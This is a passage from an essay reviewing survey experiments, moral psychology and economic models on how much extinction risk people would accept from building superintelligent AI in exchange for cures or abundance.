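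People who approve research seem to be more cautious than people who would take part in it. Members of the boards that review medical research were more likely than the public to think the risks of early cancer trials in children outweigh the benefits, according to Relias Media's *Parents, IRBs Hold Different Views on Phase I Pediatric Oncology Trials*. For *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'*, researchers interviewed 36 people about HIV cure studies. One policy-maker or ethicist thought very serious harm to more than 2% or 3% of participants would probably be too much, while some interviewees with HIV set no upper limit.

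This caution doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment, since people blame a board if a participant dies but usually not if a cure arrives late. Still, some patients in Murray's survey said they would accept a 99% risk of death, which is a good reason to have someone else check patients' choices.

### Why a patient's limit doesn't transfer to extinction

Each patient can choose whether to accept a 10% risk of death for an HIV cure or stay on the pills, so doctors don't need a single limit for everyone. An AI project would need one. If it went ahead at a risk of 1%, it would impose that risk on people like the 16% in Murray's survey who wouldn't take the cure even at those odds. Setting the limit at the median answer would override nearly half of the population, and requiring unanimous consent would let the most cautious person decide for everyone. Medical studies don't help in choosing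 between these rules, because individual treatment decisions don't require combining people's answers.

Patients can also assume that if they die, other people will survive. Suppose 1,000 people each take a drug with a 10% risk of death. About 100 die, and 900 are cured. If those 1,000 people were all of humanity and took a single 10% gamble together, there would be a 90% chance that everyone was cured and a 10% chance that everyone died. The average number of deaths is 100 in both cases. But in the first case, doctors would notice the early deaths and could withdraw the drug, and the survivors could raise the children of those who died.

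When patients say how much risk of death they would accept, they assume that the people close to them will survive. In the survey that Kemper describes, people with children were less willing to give up length of life, presumably because they wanted to be there for their children. None of those parents had to consider a treatment that might also kill their children. The Crohn's studies are slightly closer to the case of AI extinction because parents chose risks for a child, but the rest of the family would survive if the child died.

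Finally, a regulator can compare the highest risk patients say they would accept with the number of people a drug has harmed, as Johnson's group did for natalizumab. Nobody could check a limit for extinction risk this way, because no one would survive to record an extinction.

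## How a promised good future changes judgments of extinction

How much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends partly on the future humanity would otherwise have had. Promising a wonderful future in a trade-off question therefore raises the value of success, but it may also raise the value of what extinction would destroy.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

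If you count only deaths, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills another 80 million. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit pointed out that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the last 1% of people may carry nearly all of human history with them. He thought this should also persuade people who care little about the total amount of happiness, because the greatest achievements in science, art and justice probably lie ahead. (He later argued against the view that only existing people count, in an article published in 2017.)

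Both ways of thinking rank extinction last, so we can tell them apart by how large people judge the differences between outcomes to be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the present is worth 1, and a catastrophe kills 80% of people. Someone who only counts deaths would value the aftermath at 0.2, which makes the first difference 0.8 and the second 0.2. Someone who expects the survivors to recover almost everything might value it at 0.9, which makes the second difference nine times the first. Anyone who values the aftermath above 0.5 thinks the second difference is greater.

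### The 2019 experiments

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first paper to test Parfit's guess about most people on the public. The researchers replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The researchers classed people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

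They randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain to one of five versions:

- The plain version described the three outcomes and nothing else.
- The zebra version had the catastrophes kill 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterility version, 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, but nobody died.
- The reminder version asked people to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.
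- In the good-future version, humanity goes on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". If 80% die, humanity first recovers to its original size.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave the plain and good-future versions to 196 students at the University of Oxford.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
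|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among people who gave the expected ranking. In Britain and the United States, between 78% and 92% of each group gave that ranking. If you count everyone who saw each version, the British shares are 19% for the plain version and 67% for the good-future version, so the exclusions can't account for the increase. Three of the test statistics printed for the British sample don't match the counts, but in each case the counts imply a stronger effect.

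Parfit was right about most people, at least when they read the plain version. Schubert and his colleagues think people focus on the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity already has a great many. That would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when humans became sterile and nobody died. The sterility result was weaker among Americans and may be due to chance.

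The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries. It contained little that people couldn't have worked out themselves, so apparently many hadn't thought about the future. The researchers also tested 71 people, recruited through a newsletter and social media groups, who considered reducing risks to humanity's survival the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the good-future version. The reminder presumably made less difference to this group because they already had the long term in mind.

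It's less clear which part of the good-future version had the effect. This version added about 27 percentage points in each country compared with the reminder, which Schubert and colleagues attribute to the quality of the future. But participants who saw it also read that recovery was certain, rather than only possible as in the reminder, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. A version with certain recovery and a long but mediocre future would help separate these explanations.

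An earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team supports the researchers' explanation. People who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. But on average, respondents expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, so most people probably don't picture a future like the one in the good-future text when they answer a question about AI.

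### A good future with and without the gamble

In the version in the bottom row of the table, humanity gets the wonderful future if there is no catastrophe, and nobody has to gamble for it. Everything good about that future adds to the loss if everyone dies, so the result isn't evidence that people would take risks to reach it. Kruger's vote offers the cures and the wealth as results of building superintelligence, which makes the same promises a reason to accept the risk.

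The person in the earlier example, who values the promised future at 1.25, has a maximum acceptable risk of 20% if an AI project is the only way to get there. The maximum falls to 4% if declining is worth 1.2, as it would be if a slower route led to the same future with no risk and waiting reduced the gain by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.2. At a 10% risk of extinction, accepting is worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 in both cases, so the person should accept if there is no slower route and decline if there is one.

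This person wants the cures just as much in both cases. But when the slower route is available, they gain only 0.05 more from success than from waiting, and they lose 1.2 from extinction instead of 1.

The next table gives the maximum acceptable risk when the value of the promised future rises from 1.25 to 2.

| Other ways to reach the future | Promised future worth 1.25 | Promised future worth 2 |
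|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| A safe route, where waiting costs a fifth of the gain | 4% | 10% |
| A safe route, where waiting costs 0.05 | 4% | 2.5% |

In the bottom row, a better future lowers the risk the person should accept. Whether that row applies depends on why the future is better. If each year of it is better, each year of waiting is a greater loss, as in the middle row. If it lasts longer, a few decades of delay are no greater a loss than before, but extinction destroys more, as in the bottom row. Readers of the good-future text were promised both a better world and a very long one, so we can't tell which row applies to them.

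The slower route is worth no more than the present to someone who thinks only of themselves and would die before it delivered the cures, so the highest extinction risk they would accept goes back up to 20%.

The slower route is also worth less if something else might kill everyone in the meantime. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, makes the similar point that it is better to consume before an extinction risk materialises. If there is a 5% chance of extinction during the wait, declining is worth 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, and the maximum acceptable risk rises from 4% to about 9%. If the chance is 15%, the maximum is about 18%, nearly as high as if there were no slower route.

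*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports those two figures as Americans' and Chinese people's median estimates of the chance of extinction this century. The calculation assumes that a successful project would end the other dangers and that none of the 5% or 15% comes from AI. Respondents may well have counted AI among the causes, in which case waiting could remove part of the risk.

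A trade-off question that doesn't mention alternatives leaves respondents to guess whether there is a safer route to the same benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, many Americans favored waiting for proof of safety, which suggests that they believe in a slower route, or at least want one. A researcher could tell half of the respondents that the project is the only way to get the benefits, and the other half that the same benefits will arrive 40 years later at almost no risk. Within each half, some people would read about modest benefits and others about spectacular ones. If people reason as the formula assumes, spectacular benefits should increase support for the project a lot in the first half, and less or not at all in the second.

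### Limits of comparing outcomes

Schubert's participants never said what probability of extinction they would accept, and it can't be calculated from their answers. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a future with no catastrophe is 1, finding extinction uniquely bad implies only that a participant values the aftermath of the smaller catastrophe above 0.5. The same participant might value a future without disease at 1.01 or at 10, so their maximum acceptable risk could be about 1% or 90%.

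The catastrophe also happens without anyone choosing to risk it. Judging how bad an event would be is different from deciding whether to let a company risk it. A person could think extinction is only slightly worse than losing 80% of humanity and still reject both risks. The participants also had no reason to dispute the good future, because they didn't have to accept a risk to get it. Respondents who do have to accept one are more likely to ask whether that future would really arrive.

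A bigger worry for trade-off surveys is how easily the answers changed. In a blog post, Schubert (2019) calls people's views on the badness of extinction "relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about the question. One sentence about future generations might therefore lower the risk that respondents say they accept. But the reminder may have moved people towards the view they would reach by thinking longer, since people in the British and American samples who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, though, and people who do well on such a test aren't necessarily right about extinction.

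### Later work on future generations

The American and Oxford studies count as replications, but the same team ran them. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no replication by anyone else. The later studies measured related judgments instead.

In three surveys between 2022 and 2024, two in the United States and one in China, Coleman and colleagues found that 66% to 70% of people thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The standard-gamble formula doesn't work for the last two groups. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the present has reason to accept almost any risk for any improvement, so a researcher who found them accepting a 50% risk would be wrong to conclude that they badly wanted the cures. Perhaps some people in these groups were taking a detached view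 of the species and would answer differently if the question mentioned their own death.

When Coleman's team gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the immediate victims. Like the effect of the reminder in 2019, this suggests that people care about the long term once somebody mentions it.

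The same researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the first American survey and 40% in the Chinese one. These are not maximum acceptable risks, since someone can refuse to add even a 1% risk of extinction and still think healthcare matters more. But like maximum acceptable risks, they are extinction probabilities that people had to come up with, and they proved easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million.

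The lower thresholds did not change how people divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by outcomes changed neither the thresholds nor the priorities. So explaining this calculation to respondents before a trade-off question may not make their answers more consistent with it.

Parfit's argument gives great weight to people who don't exist yet. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public gives them any. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, 157 Americans rated adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people at 5.06 on average. In a second study, the average rating for adding such a person to a world of 10 billion was 4.74. People seem to think a happy life is worth creating, so they can regard the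 absence of future people as a loss.

The size of that loss doesn't seem to grow steadily with the number of people. Participants in another of the studies preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the researchers had ruled out overcrowding and shortages. These figures counted the people alive at one time in civilisations that last for millions of years, so the participants may still have valued a longer future. But a survey that mentions trillions of future lives to convey how bad extinction would be may have less effect than its designers expect. In a discussion of *The psychology of population ethics* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Caviola advises caution about simply accepting such intuitive reactions.

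*Responsibility to future generations* draws on four surveys in 34 countries and reports that people care about the welfare of future generations even when it means fewer benefits for the present one. That attitude would favour the slower route to a cure. But the paper is about climate change, where protecting future generations usually means giving up money or convenience, whereas many people alive today would die during a 40-year wait for a cure.

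## Experiments on whether people will trade what they hold sacred

The standard-gamble formula can't account for people who want the cures badly and still accept no risk. According to psychologists who study moral judgment, some people refuse because they think it is wrong to trade certain things, such as human lives, for anything else.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values come from rules about what a person may do. Someone who follows such a rule cares about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. For example, Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe people with a protected value for forests who say they shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest. They also tend to say that destroying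 a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

Protected values usually concern acts more than omissions. A rule against gambling with everyone's lives would forbid building a risky AI but not waiting, even if millions died in the meantime of diseases the AI could have cured. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios people with protected values were more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to act. Someone who thinks saving the sick is an absolute duty might feel obliged to build the AI.

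Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, put more weight on the act of comparing. In their view, a parent who works out a price for their child has already failed as a parent, even if they refuse the money. They therefore expected people to be angry at anyone who even considers a taboo trade-off, which exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. They expected more sympathy for someone facing a tragic trade-off between two sacred things, such as one life and another.

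People disagree about what is taboo. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock's team recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and about buying things that are illegal to sell, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the illegal ones, but libertarian students showed hardly any annoyance at either.

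### The hospital administrator

In their next experiment, the researchers compared trading a life for money with trading a life for a life. The 228 participants read about Robert, who directs health care management at a large hospital. In half of the versions, he had one liver to give to one of two dying boys, Johnny, aged five, and another aged six. In the other half, he could save Johnny with a transplant that cost $1 million, or spend the money on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors.

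Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought for a long time. He then either saved Johnny or didn't, which made eight versions in all. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| What Robert chose | Thought for a long time | Decided quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
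| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Participants were angriest when Robert thought hard about the money and then let Johnny die. They judged him more harshly for thinking hard even when he chose to save Johnny rather than the money. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

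This could be a problem for trade-off surveys, such as those that ask what risk of extinction a person would accept for ten times their income. Interviewers want respondents to think slowly about lives and money, as Robert did, but respondents can avoid this by quickly answering zero.

However, the participants were judging somebody else's choice, and nobody had to weigh a probability. The $1 million would also have bought equipment and doctors, which would presumably have saved other patients, so Robert could have described even that choice as one between lives. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

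### A prediction about cures and abundance

Risking extinction from AI to get cures means weighing lives against lives, as with the two boys, while risking it for abundance means weighing lives against wealth, as with Johnny and the $1 million. If Tetlock and colleagues are right, fewer people should refuse the trade for cures than the trade for abundance. People should also think better of a leader who agonises over taking the risk for cures than of one who agonises over taking it for wealth.

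This is only a prediction. Searches up to October 2026, which were not exhaustive, found no experiment that had tested it on AI.

A test would have to measure refusal as well as support, because people who accept more risk for cures than for wealth may simply value cures more. The prediction is about people who say they would accept zero risk however large the benefit.

The closest evidence is a study in which Baron and Leshner asked 49 people, recruited online, to imagine being a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered variety of wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several wild species. When the benefit was cheaper wheat and more profit for American farmers, in 30% of answers people would approve the wheat only if it did no harm, or would not approve it at all. The share fell to 19% both when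 the benefit was more grain for countries with shortages and when the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but halving child malnutrition is also a bigger benefit than a lower price. Among people who also called the wheat or its risk immoral, the type of benefit made no clear difference.

People don't trade lives one for one, either. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, a vaccine would prevent 1,000 children from dying but would kill some, and participants gave the largest number of deaths at which they would still use it. Across eight questions like this, some about forests or dolphins, the average limit was between 40% and 51% of the harm prevented. So people might be less likely to refuse a trade for cures than one for abundance, but still accept much less risk than a simple count of lives would justify.

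For some people, having lives on both sides of the trade may make no difference. The forum commenter who called any limit on extinction risk monstrous rejected immortality as well as leisure and space travel. The difference could also shrink if developers described abundance as an end to deaths from poverty, because that would again put lives on both sides.

Other people object to AI itself. Researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that most opponents of AI wouldn't change their views even if it proved safe and beneficial. In a comment on the newsletter Speak and Regret, a member of the team explains that these people said they wouldn't change their minds however much good or little harm an application did. The applications included art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions,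 so the same people might make an exception for medicine. If they didn't, they would turn down cures even at no risk, and extinction wouldn't be the reason they answered a trade-off question by accepting zero risk.

### When adding a benefit backfired

Two sets of field studies suggest that an extra benefit sometimes hardens people against an offer.

Richard Titmuss had argued that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. Economists had generally assumed that payment would add to people's existing motives. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) took up Titmuss's claim by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, with and without compensation.

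Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% of 305 residents would accept a waste site without payment, and 24.6% would accept it with payment. In another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when payment was offered. The offers went up to $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. In the larger survey, the percentages equal about 155 and 75 people, so if all 305 answered both questions, at least 80 would accept the site without payment but reject it with payment.

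The usual explanation is that these people saw accepting the site as a duty to their country, and the payment turned it into a sale. Probably little of this carries over to superintelligence, because few Americans think building it is a good idea, so a payment has little sense of duty to undermine. The effect might matter more for people who would accept a small risk for the sake of the sick, if an AI company also offered to pay them.

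Payment doesn't always backfire. Some incentives have increased blood donations, the case Titmuss began with. *Incentatives and Siting Process for RW facilities* cites limited evidence from a 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin that incentives may also raise local support for nuclear waste sites. It suggests that residents may first need some local control and a guarantee of safety, which nobody could give alongside a 10% risk of extinction.

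In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza about compromises that all of them opposed, such as giving up land or the refugees' right of return. To distinguish people who held something sacred from people who merely wanted it very much, the researchers classed respondents as moral absolutists if they said no benefit to their own side could ever justify the compromise. This group made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

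Each person then read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. One experiment with settlers used these:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states.
- Israel does the same, and the United States pays it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Israel does the same without the money, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

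The money made settlers who weren't absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it, as you would expect from the formula. But it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The students split the same way, and absolutist refugees also reacted badly to an added benefit.

A sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, even though the researchers had designed the sacrifice to be of no practical use to them. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger, and cut settlers' intense support for violence to about a quarter. An AI developer might do the equivalent by giving up something it cares about deeply, though it's hard to think of anything a company holds sacred.

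These experiments measured anger and support for violence, so they show that opposition grew stronger, not that fewer people said yes. In another experiment the added benefit wasn't money but that the settlers would live "in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism", and the absolutists reacted badly to that too. This counts somewhat against the prediction about cures, because freedom from war saves lives. But the settlers were being asked to give up land or recognise a rival claim to it, while people considering an AI gamble for cures would be risking lives to save lives.

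A later article on the will to fight, *What Sustains Wars* (2025), still warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire. But *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 deals to the status quo. The most popular deals offered tangible benefits to daily life, such as freedom of movement. Both papers could be right, since a deal can please a population on average while making its absolutists angrier.

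### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people who say "never" haven't tried very hard to think of an exception. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down a whole old-growth forest, and in 57% of cases the students said no benefit could justify the action. When asked to think of a benefit that would justify it, the students came up with one for about half of these refusals, but they withdrew only about a tenth of the refusals.

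In a later experiment with 63 people, the researchers asked people to think of exceptions on only half of the issues. Refusals on those issues fell from 48% to 34%, while refusals on the others stayed at about 46%. In total, the people whom the researchers challenged dropped 17 of their 51 refusals. They kept another 16 even though they had just named an exception.

Refusals also weakened when the harm was less likely. The next table shows how often people in the wheat study would approve the wheat if its benefit were certain.

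| Chance of harm | People who had accepted only zero harm | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Anyone who meant "no harm" literally should never have approved a policy that risked it. Baron and Leshner point out that if you repeat a 10% risk of losing a species often enough, you will almost certainly lose some species, so a person who can't accept the loss shouldn't accept the policy. Perhaps people treat a risk of one in ten million as zero.

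The order of the questions also mattered in a follow-up on ten other issues. People approved of risks to their protected values 36% of the time if they rated the risks first, but 18% of the time if they stated their principles first.

The researchers call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but people gave way mostly when the chance of harm was tiny, which makes the finding less encouraging for an AI project than it sounds. Even Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million is 30 times as high as the lowest risk in the table. When the risk was one in ten, as in Kruger's vote, people who had ruled out any harm approved the wheat in only about one case in thirteen, even though the worst possible outcome was a few deaths or the loss of some wild species.

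### Sorting the zeros

Survey researchers who ask what a forest is worth in dollars have long had trouble with respondents who refuse to name a sum. They call these refusals protest responses. A zero on an AI trade-off question could be a protest, or it could come from someone who doubts the offer or truly refuses to trade.

In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 50 people picked from a list of reasons for accepting or rejecting each action. In 38% of cases, the person couldn't imagine any situation that would make the action acceptable. In 28%, they rejected it as a general rule but allowed exceptions, and in 9%, they thought real exceptions existed but people couldn't recognise them reliably. A yes-or-no question would have hidden these differences. Someone who gave the last answer might think superintelligence could be worth the risk, but not trust anyone to judge when it is.

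To find out why some respondents say they would accept zero risk, a researcher could first offer them a risk of one in ten million. Anyone who accepts it has a very low limit rather than a rule against trading. Those who refuse would choose the statement closest to their reason and answer one more question.

| Reason for answering zero | What it suggests | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the right to decide this for everyone | Objection to the question | Would you accept the risk if a fair global vote approved it? |
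| The cures won't arrive, or the real risk is higher | Disbelief in the offer | How likely do you think the cures and the disaster are? |
| Risking extinction is wrong, whatever the benefit | True refusal | What if the AI removed a larger risk of extinction from another cause? |

A person who says yes to the last question has no absolute rule against risking extinction, but may still refuse to risk it for cures. Most of the exceptions to protected values in Baron and Leshner's experiment were of this kind, such as sacrificing some species to save more.

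Some respondents will deny that they have to choose. Baron and Leshner asked people which of two government programmes they would cut. When people had called cuts to both unacceptable, 23% of answers said that "choices like this can always be avoided", compared with 12% for programmes they were willing to cut. A respondent who gave this answer in an AI survey would not believe the trade-off, because they would expect a safer way to get the cures.

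The researcher should also challenge people who did accept a risk. If only the zeros get follow-up questions, answers can only go up.

Choosing which zeros to keep can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 people state the highest risk of extinction they would accept for a cure for all disease. Of these, 32 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 8 say 21%. The other 40 say zero, 10 because they object to the question, 18 because they don't believe the offer and 12 because they truly refuse the trade. The limits add up to 300 percentage points, so the average for all 100 people is 3%.

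| Who the researcher drops | People left | Average limit | Share who accept a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 3.0% | 60% |
| Objectors | 90 | 3.3% | 67% |
| Disbelievers | 82 | 3.7% | 73% |
| True refusers | 88 | 3.4% | 68% |
| Objectors and disbelievers | 72 | 4.2% | 83% |
| Everyone who said zero | 60 | 5.0% | 100% |

The median is 1% in every row, so it is a safer figure to report than the average, at least with these numbers.

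One reason to drop objectors and disbelievers is that their zeros don't measure what they would risk for a cure they believed in. But dropping them assumes that they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, and people who distrust AI companies may well be more cautious in general. It would be better to keep disbelievers and use the probabilities they give in the follow-up. True refusers have answered the question, so dropping them along with the other zeros would wrongly suggest that everyone accepts a 1% risk.

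A true refuser's effect on an average also depends on what researchers average. Baron and Leshner note that if researchers average the value people place on a forest, one person who calls it infinite makes the average infinite. If researchers average risk limits instead, the same person's limit is zero, and the 12 refusers in the example lower the average only from 5.0% to 4.2%. Researchers should therefore report the number of true refusers separately.

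## How much risk the benefits would justify on paper

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk a benefit is worth by assigning values to wealth, years of life and future people. The results show how much risk a person with those values should accept if they were consistent. They aren't evidence of what people choose, because they don't come from survey answers.

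### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep the calculation simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption permanently. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", and his growth rate is about five times the US rate over the past 150 years.

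To compare a risk of death with economic growth, Jones puts both in the same units. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 by dividing the typical figure of $10 million for a 40-year-old's life by the 40 years they have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth switching on.

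As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, a 1% risk amounts to a loss of 1% × 10, or 10%. That equals the gain from growth, so society should stop taking the risk.

How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the calculation for γ = 1 is:

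- A year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which makes *c* about 55.
- At 10% growth, compounded continuously, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years.
- The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is about 67%, so the chance of extinction is about one in three.

When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57. This takes about 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

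| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when society stops | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk | Maximum acceptable risk for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% | 3% |

The last column applies the standard-gamble formula to Jones's values. Its figures are higher than the total risk because Jones calculates the best time to stop, and someone who could only take or leave the whole gain should accept a little more risk than someone who could stop at that time.

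The result for γ = 1 looks reckless, and it is also very sensitive to the assumed risk. Doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% raises the expected loss to 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain. Society should then never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. Estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. Suppose γ is 2, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and the annual risk is 1%. A person who consumes half the US average should want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%. A person who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and should not want the AI to run at all.

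The starting value of six is uncertain. Economists usually estimate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job. Jones applies it to a much larger risk that falls on everyone, which people may not treat in the same way.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. With today's standard of living worth 6 and death worth 0, Jones's functions give these values:

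| Consumption | Value if γ is 1 | Maximum acceptable risk | Value if γ is 2 | Maximum acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 0% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 40% | 6.98 | 14% |
| Infinite | no limit | any risk short of 100% | 7.0 | 14% |

When γ is 2, a tenfold rise in consumption gives people 90% of the benefit they could ever get from more wealth. Infinite wealth therefore justifies hardly any more risk than ten times today's income. If survey respondents accepted the same risk for both, that would not show that they ignore the size of the benefit.

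These figures assume that nothing improves without AI. In a fuller version of the model, Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI and that 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. Using the AI in this version carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| What the AI brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
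|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the limit is now 7.1%, half the figure in the previous table. After discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so only the other half can justify any risk.

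Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and for γ = 2 it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives account for nearly all of the 29%, since Jones's equation gives about 26% if growth stays at 2% and only the death rate falls. He says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people can expect to live. Extra years of life also keep their value as people get richer, while extra money is worth less to them.

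So people who reason like this should accept much more risk for cures than for abundance, even if they see nothing taboo about trading lives for money. But the model assumes that people value each extra year as much as the one before, apart from ordinary discounting. That may not be true of the bowel patients who accepted no more risk for ten relapse-free years than for five.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about wealth. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the faster growth that could follow if AI outperformed people at every economically valuable task and took over the main decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the AI at all if some risk remains. This doesn't hold if consumption can make life better without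 limit, which in Jones's model means a γ of 1 or less. When γ is above 1, faster growth alone justifies very little risk.

Even in the exceptional case, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay a lot to make AI safer. Similarly, a person who votes to accept a 10% risk may still support expensive safety research because they would prefer a lower risk.

### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom starts his calculation with length of life and leaves out money. He estimates that people have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's annual death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about 1,400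 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

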